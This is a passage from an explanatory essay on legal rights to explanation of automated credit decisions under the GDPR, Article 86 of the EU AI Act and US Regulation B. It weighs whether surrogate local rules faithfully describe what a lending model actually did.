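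A local rule alone can fail to satisfy this duty. Suppose the loan model rejects an applicant who has only a stable income. The rule "if neither D nor H, reject" has no exceptions, and it implies that she would have been rejected with or without that income. But it doesn't show that the lender used her income. If the lender's program is the counter, which adds up the three features, it used her income and counted it in her favour. The rule alone therefore doesn't describe which data the lender used and how. The equally short sentence "we count three features, you have one, and you need two" does.

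The words "actually applied" suggest that the Court requires computational faithfulness, although it doesn't use that term. A surrogate's rule is hard to defend under that wording because it describes a procedure that the company never applied to the customer. Someone might still accept the rule as a simplified account of the real procedure, and the ruling, as the press release presents it, doesn't specify how much a company may simplify. A lender that decides by a short rule list avoids this question, which is a legal reason to follow Rudin's advice and use readable models.

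Local rules are a better fit for the Court's remark about different data. The lender could tell the applicant that either low debt or a long history would have led to approval. But it would have to check this against the model, since the changes LORE suggested often failed to reverse the decision.

The Austrian court that referred the case also pointed out that if the customer can't check the explanation, a company could give her false information and the right would be worthless. An expert appointed by that court recommended disclosing the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of scores calculated in the same way over the surrounding year. The list would let her compare the explanation with other results.

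A company may object that the formula is a trade secret or that the scores would reveal other people's data. The CJEU has ruled that the company must then give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Disclosure to the authority could solve part of the auditing problem if it includes access to the model itself.

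The duty covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the legal site Mondaq, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score from another company counts as such a decision if a business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even for decisions that are not fully automated. A person can ask for one if an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The high-risk systems include most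 of those that assess creditworthiness. Where other EU law already provides the same right, that law applies instead.

A local rule could help explain the main elements of a decision. If a bank employee rejects an applicant after reading a model's output, "neither low debt nor a long history" may summarise why the output was negative. But the rule doesn't describe the system's role, so the applicant would also need to know whether the employee could overrule the model and whether anything else affected the decision. Because Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", it may leave more room for a simplified account, but an explanation that misstates the main elements can't be meaningful.

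Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the AI Act's main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the delay also covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems but depends on the Act's definition of them. Either way, Article 86 should apply to credit scoring by then. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time.

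### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law imposes a narrower but more specific duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The regulation's official commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may cite only factors in that system and can't leave out a principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

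A local rule can meet this standard in simple cases. For the applicant with only a stable income, "neither low debt nor a long history" gives two reasons, and both are factors in the loan model. An applicant with none of the three features is a harder case. Any two missing features are enough for a rejection, so a method that returns one sufficient reason names two and omits the third. If the lender uses the program that counts features, the third counted against her just as much, and omitting it could break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. The lender could avoid this by listing all her sufficient reasons and citing every feature in them.

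Another risk is that rules from methods that use only a model's outputs can include features the model doesn't use, such as hair and teeth in the anchor for the pit viper. A lender that gave such a feature as a reason would be citing a factor it had never scored, even if the rule matched all its decisions.

The American duty is easier to meet in other respects. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also lets the lender choose how to select the principal reasons from a score. One permitted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.
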